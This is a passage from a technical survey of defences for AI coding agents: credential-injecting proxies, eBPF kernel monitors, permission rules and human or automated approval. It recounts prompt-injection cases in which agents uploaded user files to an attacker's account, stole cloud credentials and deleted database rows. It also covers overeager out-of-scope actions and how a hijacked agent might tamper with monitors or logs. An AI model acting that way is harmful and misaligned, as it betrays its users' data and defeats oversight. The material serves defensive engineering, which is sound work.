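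A program that *pins* certificates accepts only the ones its developers specified, so it rejects the proxy's substitute. Under Nono, the connection then fails. Other programs keep their own lists of trusted authorities, which the operator has to update separately.

Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting decrypts it to insert credentials but does not filter content. A user who wants path rules has to supply another proxy, which must also enforce the domain lists and local-address check, because Claude Code stops applying them to traffic sent there. For most developers, it seems reasonable to use domain rules in general and add HTTP rules for the few services where the agent can publish something or has a powerful credential.

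### Credential injection

An agent often needs to prove its identity to a service, so denying it every key would prevent some of its work. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares the usual options. The simplest is to put an ordinary access token in the sandbox, where code can leak it. The agent can instead hold a token that only proves its identity and exchange it for very short-lived access, but many services do not support this.

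Credential injection keeps the real key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests on the way out. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes how Nono, which Luke Hinds co-founded a company to develop, does this for each tool call:

1. The developer keeps the real key in secure storage on the host, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager.
2. Nono gives the tool a *phantom credential*, a stand-in with no value to the service.
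3. The tool sends its request to Nono's proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The sandboxed process can reach only the proxy's port on the local machine, according to Nono's code documentation.
4. The proxy checks the destination, retrieves the real key and inserts it where the service expects it. Nono supports a header, part of the address, a field in the query, or the standard HTTP login.
5. The proxy forwards the request to the service and returns the reply.
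6. The tool's authority expires when the call ends.

If a program lets its user change a service's address, it can send an unencrypted request to the local port, and the proxy encrypts the request before forwarding it. This removes the need to add a certificate authority. Anthropic's deployment guidance uses this method for requests to Anthropic's models.

For other services, the guidance describes two designs. In the first, the agent calls a custom tool that passes the request to a service outside the sandbox. A Git tool, for instance, can send its commands to a proxy that logs in to the remote repository. In the second, a decrypting proxy inserts the key into ordinary web traffic. The custom tool needs no added authority but has to be written for each service, while the decrypting proxy works with any web service but requires managing certificates.

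Claude Code has a version of the decrypting design, called masking. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder for each session, and the proxy replaces it with the real key. If decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, which is inconvenient but exposes nothing. Two defaults are less cautious:

- If the user doesn't list the hosts that should receive a key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed domain. Each masked key should have its own list.
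- If the user gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, on Linux the sandboxed command can read the real file. A setting makes Claude Code deny access instead.

Programs that call Amazon's cloud use a secret key to sign each request's contents and never send the key itself, so replacing a placeholder in the request would leave an invalid signature. Claude Code's proxy has to sign the request again with the real key, which it cannot do for some kinds of request, such as streamed uploads. SSH keys are even harder to handle because SSH is not a web protocol. On Linux, Git can use SSH through Claude Code's proxy, but the sandbox must be able to read the key file. A developer who wants to block access to that file can connect to the repository over HTTPS and mask the access token.

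Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar design, in which a proxy on the host inserts the key and the sandbox holds a placeholder. It also describes an option to pass a login service's real token into the sandbox, which gives up much of the protection. This option makes sense only for a tool that fails without the real token.

### Stolen keys and misused calls

Let A(k) be everything that a service permits the holder of key k to do, and let P be the requests that the proxy forwards. If an attacker steals the key, the attacker can do anything in A(k), from any computer, until somebody revokes it. If the key stays outside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can do only what lies in

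A(k) ∩ P

and only while it has access to the proxy. This is a real improvement even when P includes every request to the service, because the attacker has to work through the agent and loses access when the session ends. But the agent can still misuse the key without seeing it. If the key permits deleting a repository and the proxy forwards the request, the repository is gone.

There are two ways to shrink the intersection. Anthropic narrows P in the web version of Claude Code, where a proxy handles all communication with Git repositories. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks the contents of each request before attaching the real GitHub token, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the session. An injected instruction to overwrite another branch would fail.

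A weaker key limits what an agent can do. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights for each session, and revoking it does not affect the user's own login. The service enforces the token's limits, just as a database rejects deletions from a credential that lacks permission to delete rows, so the proxy does not need a rule for every dangerous operation.

### Sending data to an allowed domain

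Action 6 is sending data to an approved domain, and the clearest known case involves Cowork. Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files (The Decoder, *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*). Willison (2026) drew attention to the finding on 14 January.

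Anthropic later explained the failure. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs in order to work and which also lets customers store files. A malicious document in the workspace instructed the agent to upload other workspace files to the attacker's own Anthropic account and supplied a key to that account. The agent did so, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic's admission is unusually good evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

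Credential injection would not have prevented the leak, because the attacker wanted the files and supplied a key. The leak was possible because the proxy did not check whose key the request carried. Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API, accepts only the token issued to the virtual machine sending the request, and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

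The new check runs inside the virtual machine because, according to Anthropic, its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That is a good argument against checking on the servers, but a weaker one against checking on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, where a proxy could also be configured with the expected token. An agent that took over the guest kernel could probably disable a check inside the virtual machine.

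Vercel, a cloud company, injects headers into requests from its sandboxes. These overwrite any header of the same name that the sandboxed code has set, so the code can't substitute its own credential. If a service accepts credentials in more than one header, the operator should make sure the proxy replaces or removes all of them.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a list of trusted destinations. If D is the set of allowed domains and F(d) contains every function available at domain d, the agent may use

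⋃ F(d), over all d in D

A single allowlist entry can permit far more than the user intended. In Claude Code, a saved rule that lets the web tool read pages from a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed shell commands, which can send data there as well as fetch it. A user who wants the agent to read documentation on a site where anyone can post may therefore have approved a way to publish the source code. It is safer to allow only the specific host that serves the documentation, or to add a rule that permits only reading.

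An agent may also reach other destinations through an allowed service. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over such a service can use the service's own connections. A service that fetches web pages on request could relay requests to destinations outside the allowlist, which is why Anthropic blocked the headers for fetching.

The result of the example agent's action 6 depends on what the developer allows at `api.github.com`. A domain rule alone lets the agent send the source code to any GitHub account for which it has a key. If the agent only needs to read bug reports, an HTTP rule can block all uploads. An agent that proposes code changes has to send text, though, and a proxy cannot reliably tell a legitimate change from one that contains a copied secret. In that case, the developer can at least restrict uploads to a private repository that they control, so that a leaked secret does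 not immediately reach a stranger.

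## Runtime monitoring with kernel hooks

File rules and outbound proxies mostly judge each request on its own. If a developer lets an agent read a key that its task needs, and also lets it post text to some host, the agent can leak the key without breaking either rule. *Runtime security* means observing processes as they run and judging whether their behaviour is acceptable, so it can take the order of events into account. The monitor may log the behaviour, kill the process or block the system call, depending largely on where in the kernel it attaches.

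### How a monitor gets into the kernel

Many Linux monitors use eBPF, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel. The name comes from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but according to the project's *eBPF Documentation* it no longer stands for anything, because the programs now do much more than filter packets. Before eBPF, a developer who wanted a new check in the kernel had to either persuade the Linux developers to include it or write a kernel module, which any kernel update might break.

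A program that records every file a process opens gets into the kernel as follows:

1. A developer writes it in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into *bytecode*, instructions that do not depend on the type of processor.
2. A loader passes the bytecode to the kernel with the `bpf` system call. The loader needs root's privileges or the capability `CAP_BPF`, unless the system lets ordinary users load a limited set of programs.
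3. The kernel's *verifier* checks every path through the program. It rejects programs that could run forever, read memory out of bounds or use uninitialised data.
4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions, so the program runs about as fast as the rest of the kernel.
5. The loader attaches the program to a *hook*, a point in the kernel's code such as the one where it opens a file. The kernel then runs the program each time any process reaches that point.

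The program stores its results in *maps*, tables in kernel memory that other eBPF programs and ordinary programs can read.

The eBPF verifier checks only that a program is safe for the kernel to run, so a program that spied on every process could pass. An agent should therefore never hold the privilege to load eBPF programs.

### Hooks that report and hooks that refuse

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) separates events that an eBPF program can control from events that it can only observe. *Tracepoints* are fixed points that kernel developers have placed in the code, and *kprobes* can attach to almost any kernel function. A program on either can record an event or raise an alert, but it cannot stop the operation.

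*LSM hooks* belong to Linux Security Modules, the framework that AppArmor and SELinux also use. The kernel runs them just before it completes a sensitive operation. If the program returns an error, the kernel abandons the operation and passes the error to the process. Developers have been able to attach eBPF programs to these hooks since 2020, according to O'Reilly's *What Is eBPF, and Why Is It Important?*

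*LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a short example program that runs when a process asks to change the permissions on part of its memory. If that memory is in the heap, where a process keeps data it creates as it runs, the program returns `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). A similar program on the file-opening hook could refuse to open the SSH key. It would also avoid the race that makes system-call filters unreliable for checking paths, because the hook receives the same arguments that the kernel is about to use.

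An operator has to check a monitoring policy's configured response as well as its hooks. Tetragon, an open-source monitor, comes with an example policy for kernel modules (action 7). Galletta found that this policy logs every attempt to load a module but blocks none. He wrote a version of about seven lines that uses the same hooks and blocks the load.

Tetragon can also block some operations without an LSM hook. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes how Tetragon overrides a function's return value, so the kernel never runs the function and the caller receives an error. This generally works only for system calls and security-check functions. When the decision depends on a path, overriding the security-check function is safer, because an override at the start of a system call is open to the same race as a filter.

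### Refusing an operation or killing the process

A monitor can also send `SIGKILL`, the signal that ends a process immediately. Tetragon's documentation warns that if the signal arrives during a `write` call, the data may still reach the file. The kill guarantees only that the process stops and never handles the call's result.

Killing the process is enough for some of the eight test actions. A process that dies while opening the SSH key (action 2) cannot use its contents. But if the agent overwrites a development tool (action 4), the damaged copy may remain after the process is killed. Tetragon's documentation recommends combining the kill signal with an override when the operation must not complete.

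Haesbaert, writing for the security company Elastic, calls refusing operations through LSM hooks the preferred method, but says support for it was fairly new and mostly limited to one family of processors. Elastic therefore explored killing the process as a fallback on older kernels and other processors. KubeArmor's *Differentiation* criticises tools that kill only after they observe malicious intent, because the attacker's code has already run by then.

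Neither response ends an agent's session. The harness returns the error or the killed command's output to the model, which can then try something else. This helps an honest agent find a permitted route but also gives a hijacked one another attempt, so the operator also needs a rule for when repeated refusals should end the session.

### Falco, Tetragon and KubeArmor

The best-known open-source tools were designed for servers and containers. Falco, created by the security company Sysdig, checks system calls against a set of rules and sends an alert when a call matches one. Its default rules flag new shells, unexpected network connections, and reads and writes in directories such as `/etc`. Falco does not block anything itself, but another program can act on its alerts.

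Tetragon filters events inside the kernel, so fewer reach user space. Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* presents this as a key performance improvement. When an event matches a filter, Tetragon can also override the call or send the process a signal.

KubeArmor mainly restricts what containers do rather than reporting it. Users write policies on which programs, files and network operations a container may use, and KubeArmor enforces them through AppArmor, SELinux or eBPF programs on LSM hooks. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, says KubeArmor uses eBPF to produce the accompanying alerts.

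### Rules that link events

An attacker who has taken over a program on a server might use it to read an SSH key, connect to another machine on port 22 (the usual port for SSH) and run a command. That sequence is suspicious, but many legitimate programs do each of these things individually, so a rule about any one of them would raise constant false alarms.

Galletta built BPFence, a system that enforces rules about sequences inside the kernel. His rule for this attack has three parts:

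- The condition `key_read` becomes true when a process reads a file in an `.ssh` directory, and then stays true.
- The condition `ssh_connected` becomes true when the process connects to port 22 while `key_read` is true.
- Once `ssh_connected` is true, the kernel kills the process if it tries to run another program.

BPFence compiles this rule into three eBPF programs, one per hook, which share a map that holds the conditions. According to Galletta, Falco and Tetragon cannot express the rule, because Falco's rules match single events and Tetragon's conditions inspect only the current event.

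A rule against data theft by the example agent can be simpler. Let u be the monitored unit, such as a process or a container. The kernel refuses a connection by u at time t if

u read a secret at some time s < t

The choice of u matters more for agents than for servers. An agent may print the key with `cat` and send it several steps later with `curl`. Both processes are children of the harness, so a rule that follows one process does not connect the two events. BPFence copies a process's history to its children, but `curl` is not a child of `cat`. Setting u to the agent's whole container, which BPFence also allows, fixes this.

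Because the history lasts as long as the container, one legitimate use of the key would cut off the agent's connections for the rest of the session, including the harness's connection to the model if the harness runs in the same container. BPFence can limit a rule to a time window, but the key may stay in the model's context after the window ends. It seems better to start a new container and session for each task that needs a secret.

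Galletta tested seven policies, each against one program that imitated an attack and one harmless program that behaved similarly. The monitor killed, blocked or reported every imitation, as its policy specified, and did not interfere with the harmless programs. This shows that the compiled rules work, but seven harmless programs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. He also assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the policies, which is hard to justify for a hijacked agent.

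### What monitoring costs

The web server nginx handled 147,223 requests per second with BPFence attached and 155,798 without it, a loss of 5.5%. Galletta measured an added 240 nanoseconds per file opening for a policy with one clause and 295 for a policy with twenty, most of it spent working out the file's path. He also cites an independent 2025 study by Her and colleagues, which measured overheads of 9.79% for Tetragon and 9.96% for Falco in a test that started programs repeatedly. These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

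*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared ways to capture kernel events and found that only eBPF fully met its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) reports that its prototype, which blocks forbidden calls, caused an average slowdown below 2.5% and took an average of 23 microseconds per decision.

This overhead is tiny for an agent. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded about 3,500 kernel events in a Claude Code session. Monitoring them would take less than a millisecond at 240 nanoseconds each and about 80 milliseconds at 23 microseconds each, far less than one wait for the model. The main burden of monitoring is the time people spend on its alerts.

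### Why agents are hard to baseline

Many monitors depend on a *baseline*, a description of normal behaviour that should make attacks stand out. This suits a web server, which does roughly the same things every day. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* contrasts such services with agents, whose behaviour depends on whatever text reaches the model. An agent may compile a program in the morning and search the file system for a configuration error in the afternoon.

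An agent's departure from its task is also weak evidence of an attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that agents take harmless actions outside their assigned scope at rates of up to 17.1%.

King and colleagues, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, recorded 4,047 sessions, each in a fresh container. Some contained an attack, delivered for example through a tampered MCP server, a poisoned document or a malicious request from the user. They then applied every default Falco rule that the recorded events could support.

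The rules flagged every session, harmless ones as well as attacks, so they were useless as an alarm. They flagged the harmless sessions because Claude Code ordinarily starts shells, opens `/etc/passwd` when programs load their libraries, and writes hidden temporary files. Each of these might deserve attention on a server.

King and colleagues report that counting broken rules did little to separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. The AUROC was about 0.57, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful session would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test somewhat understates what Falco can do, since users can write and adjust rules, and two of the network rules did fire more often on attacks. But an operator who installs Falco beside an agent and keeps the default rules should expect no useful signal.

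Detectors trained on such sessions did much better, reaching AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.92 from kernel events alone on attack families absent from their training. The best score fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when King and colleagues replaced network addresses and temporary file names with placeholders in both training and testing. Part of that drop reflects the loss of useful information, since a connection's destination can help reveal an attack. But for safety, the simulated thefts used addresses from reserved ranges that no real attacker would use, so the detector may have learned to recognise features specific to the experiment.

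### A hundred false alarms for five real ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that it judges N events a day, of which h are harmful. It detects a fraction d of the harmful events and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. The share of its alerts that are real is

d × h / (d × h + f × (N − h))

If 5 of 1,000,000 events are harmful, a monitor with 99% detection and a 0.01% false-alarm rate raises 0.99 × 5 ≈ 5 true alerts and 0.0001 × 999,995 ≈ 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 21 is real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would improve this ratio much more than perfect detection, which would hardly change it.

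| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 5 | 83% |

If the monitor blocks operations instead of reporting them, the same 100 errors interrupt legitimate work. Automatic blocking therefore suits rules that almost no legitimate action breaks, such as a ban on loading kernel modules, while alerts are better for ambiguous patterns.

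Judging whole sessions instead of single events improves the ratio of true to false alerts. A million events a day make up about 286 sessions of 3,500 events each. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per event would wrongly flag about 30% of harmless sessions, if errors were independent. In a test on tampered MCP servers, the best three detectors that King and colleagues trained caught 92–98% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 2.6–4.0% of harmless ones. If 5 of the 286 sessions were harmful, that would mean 7 to 11 false alerts a day and about 5 true ones, which one person could review.

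Those detectors perform better, but they analyze a session only after it has ended. They can alert the developer to revoke a stolen key but cannot prevent the theft. They were also trained on the same kinds of attacks used in the test, so new methods would probably lower these figures.

### Products made for agents

Kernel events show what ran on the machine, but often not which of the agent's actions it was part of. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent security, notes that a kernel monitor receives calls such as `connect` and `open`, never an action such as "send email". For the same reason, kernel events don't reveal the deletion of rows in the production database (action 8). The specification therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop alongside checks that have access to the agent's tool calls.

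Results from King and colleagues support combining kernel events with the agent's prompts, messages and tool descriptions. For attacks that quietly copied credentials into a log, detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.98 with kernel events and 0.59 with the agent's text. For attacks that planted misleading text in reference documents, they averaged 0.70 with kernel events and 0.91 with the agent's text. *AgentSight* (2025), a research prototype, uses eBPF to collect both kinds of evidence and pairs the text in an agent's encrypted traffic with the system calls that follow.

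Sysdig released a commercial version of this idea in 2026. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the company's claim that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's own log. Sysdig doesn't explain how it got this figure, but it is plausible, since one `make test` can start far more than seven. Sysdig also says the product instruments the harness, compares each action with company policy, blocks violations before they run, and kills the process if one gets past. Policies start in alert mode, which is sensible given the number of false alarms to expect.

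Imunify for AI Agents, from the makers of the server security product Imunify360, is for companies that host agents for customers. Its makers claim that it freezes a process in the kernel until a policy check is complete, and that it links events within one turn of the agent, such as reading an `.env` file and sending its contents out. They also argue that a container cannot distinguish a read of `README.md` from a read of an SSH key. That is true only if the key is in the container and no file rule there covers it.

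Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Until the makers publish these rates or someone tests the products independently, a buyer can measure false alarms by running the product in alert mode during a week of ordinary work.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

*ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, assumes that somebody will eventually lure an agent into malicious behaviour and that the agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any defence. This assumption is pessimistic but useful for deciding where to place a monitor. The harness writes its log under the developer's account, so a hijacked agent with that account's permissions can edit it. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF monitor, therefore trusts the kernel but not the agent's own software.

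An agent without root privileges cannot detach the eBPF programs. The weaker part is the ordinary program that loads the rules and collects the alerts, which an agent with root privileges could stop. An operator can deny the agent those privileges, have the monitor refuse new `bpf` calls from the agent's processes, and have it send its records to another machine immediately, as Airlock does with its logs. In the experiment by King and colleagues, the recorder was in the wrong place. It ran inside the agent's container, with a privilege that a malicious agent could in principle have used to interfere with it. They acknowledge this and leave the problem for later work.

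Virtual machines complicate the choice of where to run the monitor, since a monitor on the host cannot follow activity inside the guest, and one in the guest is only as secure as the guest's kernel. Running the monitor in the guest, where it can record more detail, and exporting its records immediately makes sense.

### What monitoring adds to prevention

A monitor that reports attempts to open the SSH key is useful even when a file rule already blocks them. An agent asked to fix a web page has no reason to open the key, so a blocked attempt may be the earliest sign of an injected instruction. The developer can then stop the session before the agent finds something the rules don't cover.

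Records also serve as evidence after an incident. OpenShell, the agent sandbox on which Airlock builds, produces a structured event for each connection, file access and system call. Red Hat, which ships OpenShell as a preview, shows a log in which `curl` may connect to GitHub but Claude Code may not. The log names each program and gives the reason for the refusal. Red Hat says financial firms need to prove that an agent could not have reached a resource. A log alone cannot prove this, because it records only what happened. Proof also requires the rule that blocked access, which the log can show was in force.

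Developers can use the same records to find mistakes in the rules. If the record of a refusal includes the program and destination, a developer can see whether a build failed because a rule was too narrow. Permissions that are too broad cause no failures, so nobody notices them, but a developer can compare the list of allowed hosts with the hosts the agent contacted in the past month and remove those it didn't contact.

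Monitoring rules can also guard against a kernel flaw until it is patched. Galletta ran public demonstration exploits for since-patched kernel vulnerabilities and wrote policies against the sequences of system calls the exploits relied on. One policy worked for two flaws in different parts of the kernel because attacks on both used the same sequence. An operator can load such a policy without restarting the machine and keep it until the patched kernel is installed.

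## Tool permissions, policy rules and human approval

The model must name a tool and its arguments before anything runs, so the harness has information that a kernel monitor lacks. The harness checks the tool and arguments against permission rules to decide whether the call should go ahead.

### What a permission should specify

If a developer lets an agent "use the shell", the permission covers every command in every task until the developer withdraws it. *Permission scoping* narrows this to the level of a single action. A well-scoped permission specifies the tool, the arguments it may receive, the task it serves and when it ends. A call c is permitted only if some grant g matches it in all four respects:

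tool(c) = tool(g), args(c) ∈ args(g), task(c) = task(g), time(c) ∈ period(g)

Suppose the developer asks the example agent to fix bug report 412 on GitHub and comment on it. The grant could allow `post_comment` only for that report in that repository, during this task and for one hour. An injected instruction to post source code in another repository would then fail, but an instruction to post it as a comment on report 412 would succeed because the grant doesn't restrict the comment's text. Restricting arguments works best when someone can list the allowed values in advance.

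The task is harder to check than the tool, arguments or time, because nothing in the call reliably identifies the task it serves. Policies therefore often check for an earlier event instead. A rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. A similar rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account that it looked up earlier in the session, so it can't pay an account number that the model made up.

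### Allow, ask and deny rules

Harnesses commonly use three kinds of rule for tool calls. An allow rule lets a call run without asking the user, an ask rule pauses it until the user decides, and a deny rule refuses it. If several rules match, it is safest for deny to override ask and for ask to override allow. A call that matches no rule should need the user's approval or fail.

For the example agent, a developer might choose these rules:

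| Call | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read or edit a file in the repository | Allow | This is the agent's job |
| Read a file in `~/.ssh` | Deny | The task needs no key |
| Run `make test` | Allow, inside the sandbox | The agent needs it often |
| Install a package | Ask | It brings in a stranger's code |
| Comment on a bug report | Ask | It publishes text |
| Delete database rows | Deny | Fixing a bug does not require it |

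According to Anthropic, Claude Code launched with a simple version of this scheme, which allowed reads and required approval for writes, shell commands and network access.

Products often let users configure permission rules and sandbox rules in the same settings file. The harness applies a permission rule once, before the tool runs, while the operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the tool and every child process. A deny rule for `~/.ssh` therefore stops the harness's own file tool from opening a key there, but it doesn't stop a test script started by `make test` from doing so.

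Unlike sandboxes, permission rules can also treat `read_rows` and `delete_rows` differently when both use the same connection, and they can require a person's approval. Developers need both permission rules and sandboxes, and should not rely on a deny rule in the harness to protect against hostile code.

Some products move the permission check out of the harness. AgentCore Policy, Amazon's service for agent permissions, checks tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers must treat the model as an untrusted actor, since it can hallucinate harmful actions or follow injected instructions. A hijacked agent can't edit rules held at the gateway, but the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it.

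### Why command text is a signal and not a boundary

Rules for shell commands often compare the command's text with a pattern. A pattern can't reliably identify what a command does, because many different commands can have the same effect. For example, a program can delete a directory with the usual command, a line of Python or a step in a build script. A deny rule would have to cover every version.

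An allow rule can permit more than intended because one command, such as `make test`, can have many effects, and the agent can edit the build file that determines them. In 2025, Anthropic described `cat` as one of the safe commands that Claude Code ran without asking for approval. `cat` can't change the file it reads, but it can print a private key into the model's context, so whether it is safe depends on the file.

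Matching the text of commands is useful against mistakes, because a command that deletes the wrong directory by accident isn't disguised. A rule that requires approval before any recursive delete might have saved the home directory that an agent erased in 2025. Such a rule should trigger an approval request or an alert, while file rules in the kernel enforce the limit on access.

Another approach is to check operations instead of text. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, which runs scripts written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can open a file or contact a server only through functions Rex supplies. Each function checks the operation against a policy before making the system call. If the policy forbids it, the script receives an error that the agent can take into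 account.

This solves the problem of disguised commands, because a script can delete a file only by calling a function that Rex controls. However, the agent must write its scripts in Rhai. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex as a tool for work on production systems, such as reading logs, checking disk usage and restarting services. Rex suits those jobs much better than software development, where the agent has to run compilers and test suites that weren't written for Rex.

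### One sandbox for every tool

An agent with several tools can run them all in one sandbox, but that sandbox has to permit everything that any of them needs. If tool i needs the permissions Nᵢ, each tool in a shared sandbox receives

N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ

Suppose the example agent has a test runner, which reads the source code and needs no network, and a program that fetches bug reports from `api.github.com` and needs no source files. If each had only the permissions it needs, neither could leak the source code. A shared sandbox must grant the permissions of both, so either one can read the code and upload it to GitHub.

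The fix is to run each tool, or each stage of a task, in its own sandbox. The agent could fetch the bug report in a stage with network access but no source files, then edit and test the code in a stage with source files but no network access. Sandlock can do this with pipes or by withdrawing network access partway through a run.

Separate sandboxes do not separate the model's context. The harness adds the text of the bug report to the prompt, and the model writes the commands for the next stage. An instruction hidden in the report can therefore influence the editing stage, though code in that stage still has no network connection. If a later stage publishes a comment, the model could include source code that it read earlier.

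A developer can narrow this channel by having a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context, read the untrusted text and return only structured facts. For a bug report, these might be a file name from the repository and an error type from a fixed list. Anthropic recommends the idea but warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's output more than raw tool output. The fixed format is therefore essential, because a free-text summary can pass an injected instruction on to the main agent.

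### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named a billing file in the same directory, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

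MIT CSAIL's *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* describes a case in which Alice and Bob share a project directory. Before Alice emails someone a file from it, Bob could replace that file with a symbolic link to one of her private files. Her mail program would then open the private file with her permissions.

Deleting rows in the production database (action 8) fits this pattern. Suppose a stranger puts an instruction to empty a table in a bug report, and the agent follows it. The stranger has no access to the database, but the agent has the developer's credential. The database checks the credential, which permits deletion, and removes the rows. The database has worked correctly, although nobody with authority over the data wanted the deletion. Credential injection doesn't help, because the proxy would attach the real key to the agent's request.

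Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. To let the compiler write to a file, a user would have to give it a capability for that file, and only a user who already had the capability for the billing file could pass it on. For agents, this means a request should carry only the authority of whoever made it, so a request from a stranger's bug report would carry none.

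This is hard to apply to agents because, once the developer's instructions and the stranger's text are in one prompt, the harness can't reliably trace a request to either. The developer can instead restrict the agent's authority before it reads anything untrusted. The developer can use a credential without the right to delete and, for tasks that require deletion, supply a narrow tool, such as one that deletes only test orders created before a given date.

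A successful injection could then delete some test orders at worst. Anthropic says companies can give an agent with read-only database access to far more people than one that writes to production.

### What the evidence on approval shows

Human approval is supposed to catch the harmful calls that fixed rules miss. The most informative public data, from Anthropic, cover how often people approve calls, how often the harness requests approval, and what one malicious prompt achieved.

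Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic doesn't report how often users approved harmful requests, which would be a better test. It does say that approval fatigue, the inattention that too many prompts cause, appeared within weeks of launch. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only while they are paying attention and can follow what the agent is doing.

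Claude Code's operating-system sandbox lets commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within its limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but did not say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or how it made the comparison. A reduction is plausible, since the sandbox is meant to remove prompts. However, the figure measures interruptions rather than safety, which depends on whether the sandbox is strict enough to make the missing prompts unnecessary.

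In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a prompt that an employee pasted into Claude Code led it to steal cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Human approval is a weak defence against this attack because the attacker has already deceived the person who would approve each step. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A colleague asked to approve the request might catch it, but only if they read it more carefully than the employee did.

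Approval also fails if the harness acts before prompting the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several Claude Code vulnerabilities, three of which let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a hook, which ran because Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by not reading a project's settings until the user has trusted the folder.

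A harness should ask for approval rarely and describe each action by its effect. "Delete 4,212 rows from the production table `orders`" is easier to judge than a long database command. Each approval should cover one action and then expire. AWS gives a rule of this kind for money transfers, in which a completed transfer uses up the approval.

### Automated approval

If people approve nearly everything, a second model might make better decisions about routine requests. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic says it catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked, before they run. It therefore misses about 17%. If an agent attempted five such actions in a month and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be

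1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

Human reviewers might do worse, and unlike auto mode they get tired, but without a comparable figure for people, nobody can say how much auto mode improves on them. The figure for auto mode also comes from the company that makes it. It concerns overeager agents, so it doesn't show how well auto mode withstands an attacker who writes text to deceive it.

Prompt injections are more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts with the attacker adapting each time. These results are for the model itself, not auto mode, but repeated attempts are a problem for any defence that depends on a model's judgement.

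Anthropic says it designed auto mode for situations in which controls on the agent's environment aren't available. Auto mode is better than no check there, but a missed harmful action also does the most damage there, because nothing else limits the agent. Automated approval seems safer inside a sandbox, where a missed action can reach only the workspace and a few approved hosts. A deletion in a production database should still require a person's approval.

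### Rules that depend on history

Allow, ask and deny rules usually judge each call separately. Cedar, the policy language AWS first used for its agent rules, works this way by design and always returns the same decision for the same request. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that this makes rules easy to audit but unable to set limits across a sequence of calls, such as a daily spending cap.

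Dogwood, which AWS released in July 2026, adds rule conditions based on earlier events. Its rules permit or forbid actions. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, and the policy engine refuses any action that no rule permits. For each tool call, the engine can record a request, a successful response, or an error. A rule can check whether an event happened within some period, count such events, or add up a value such as payment amounts.

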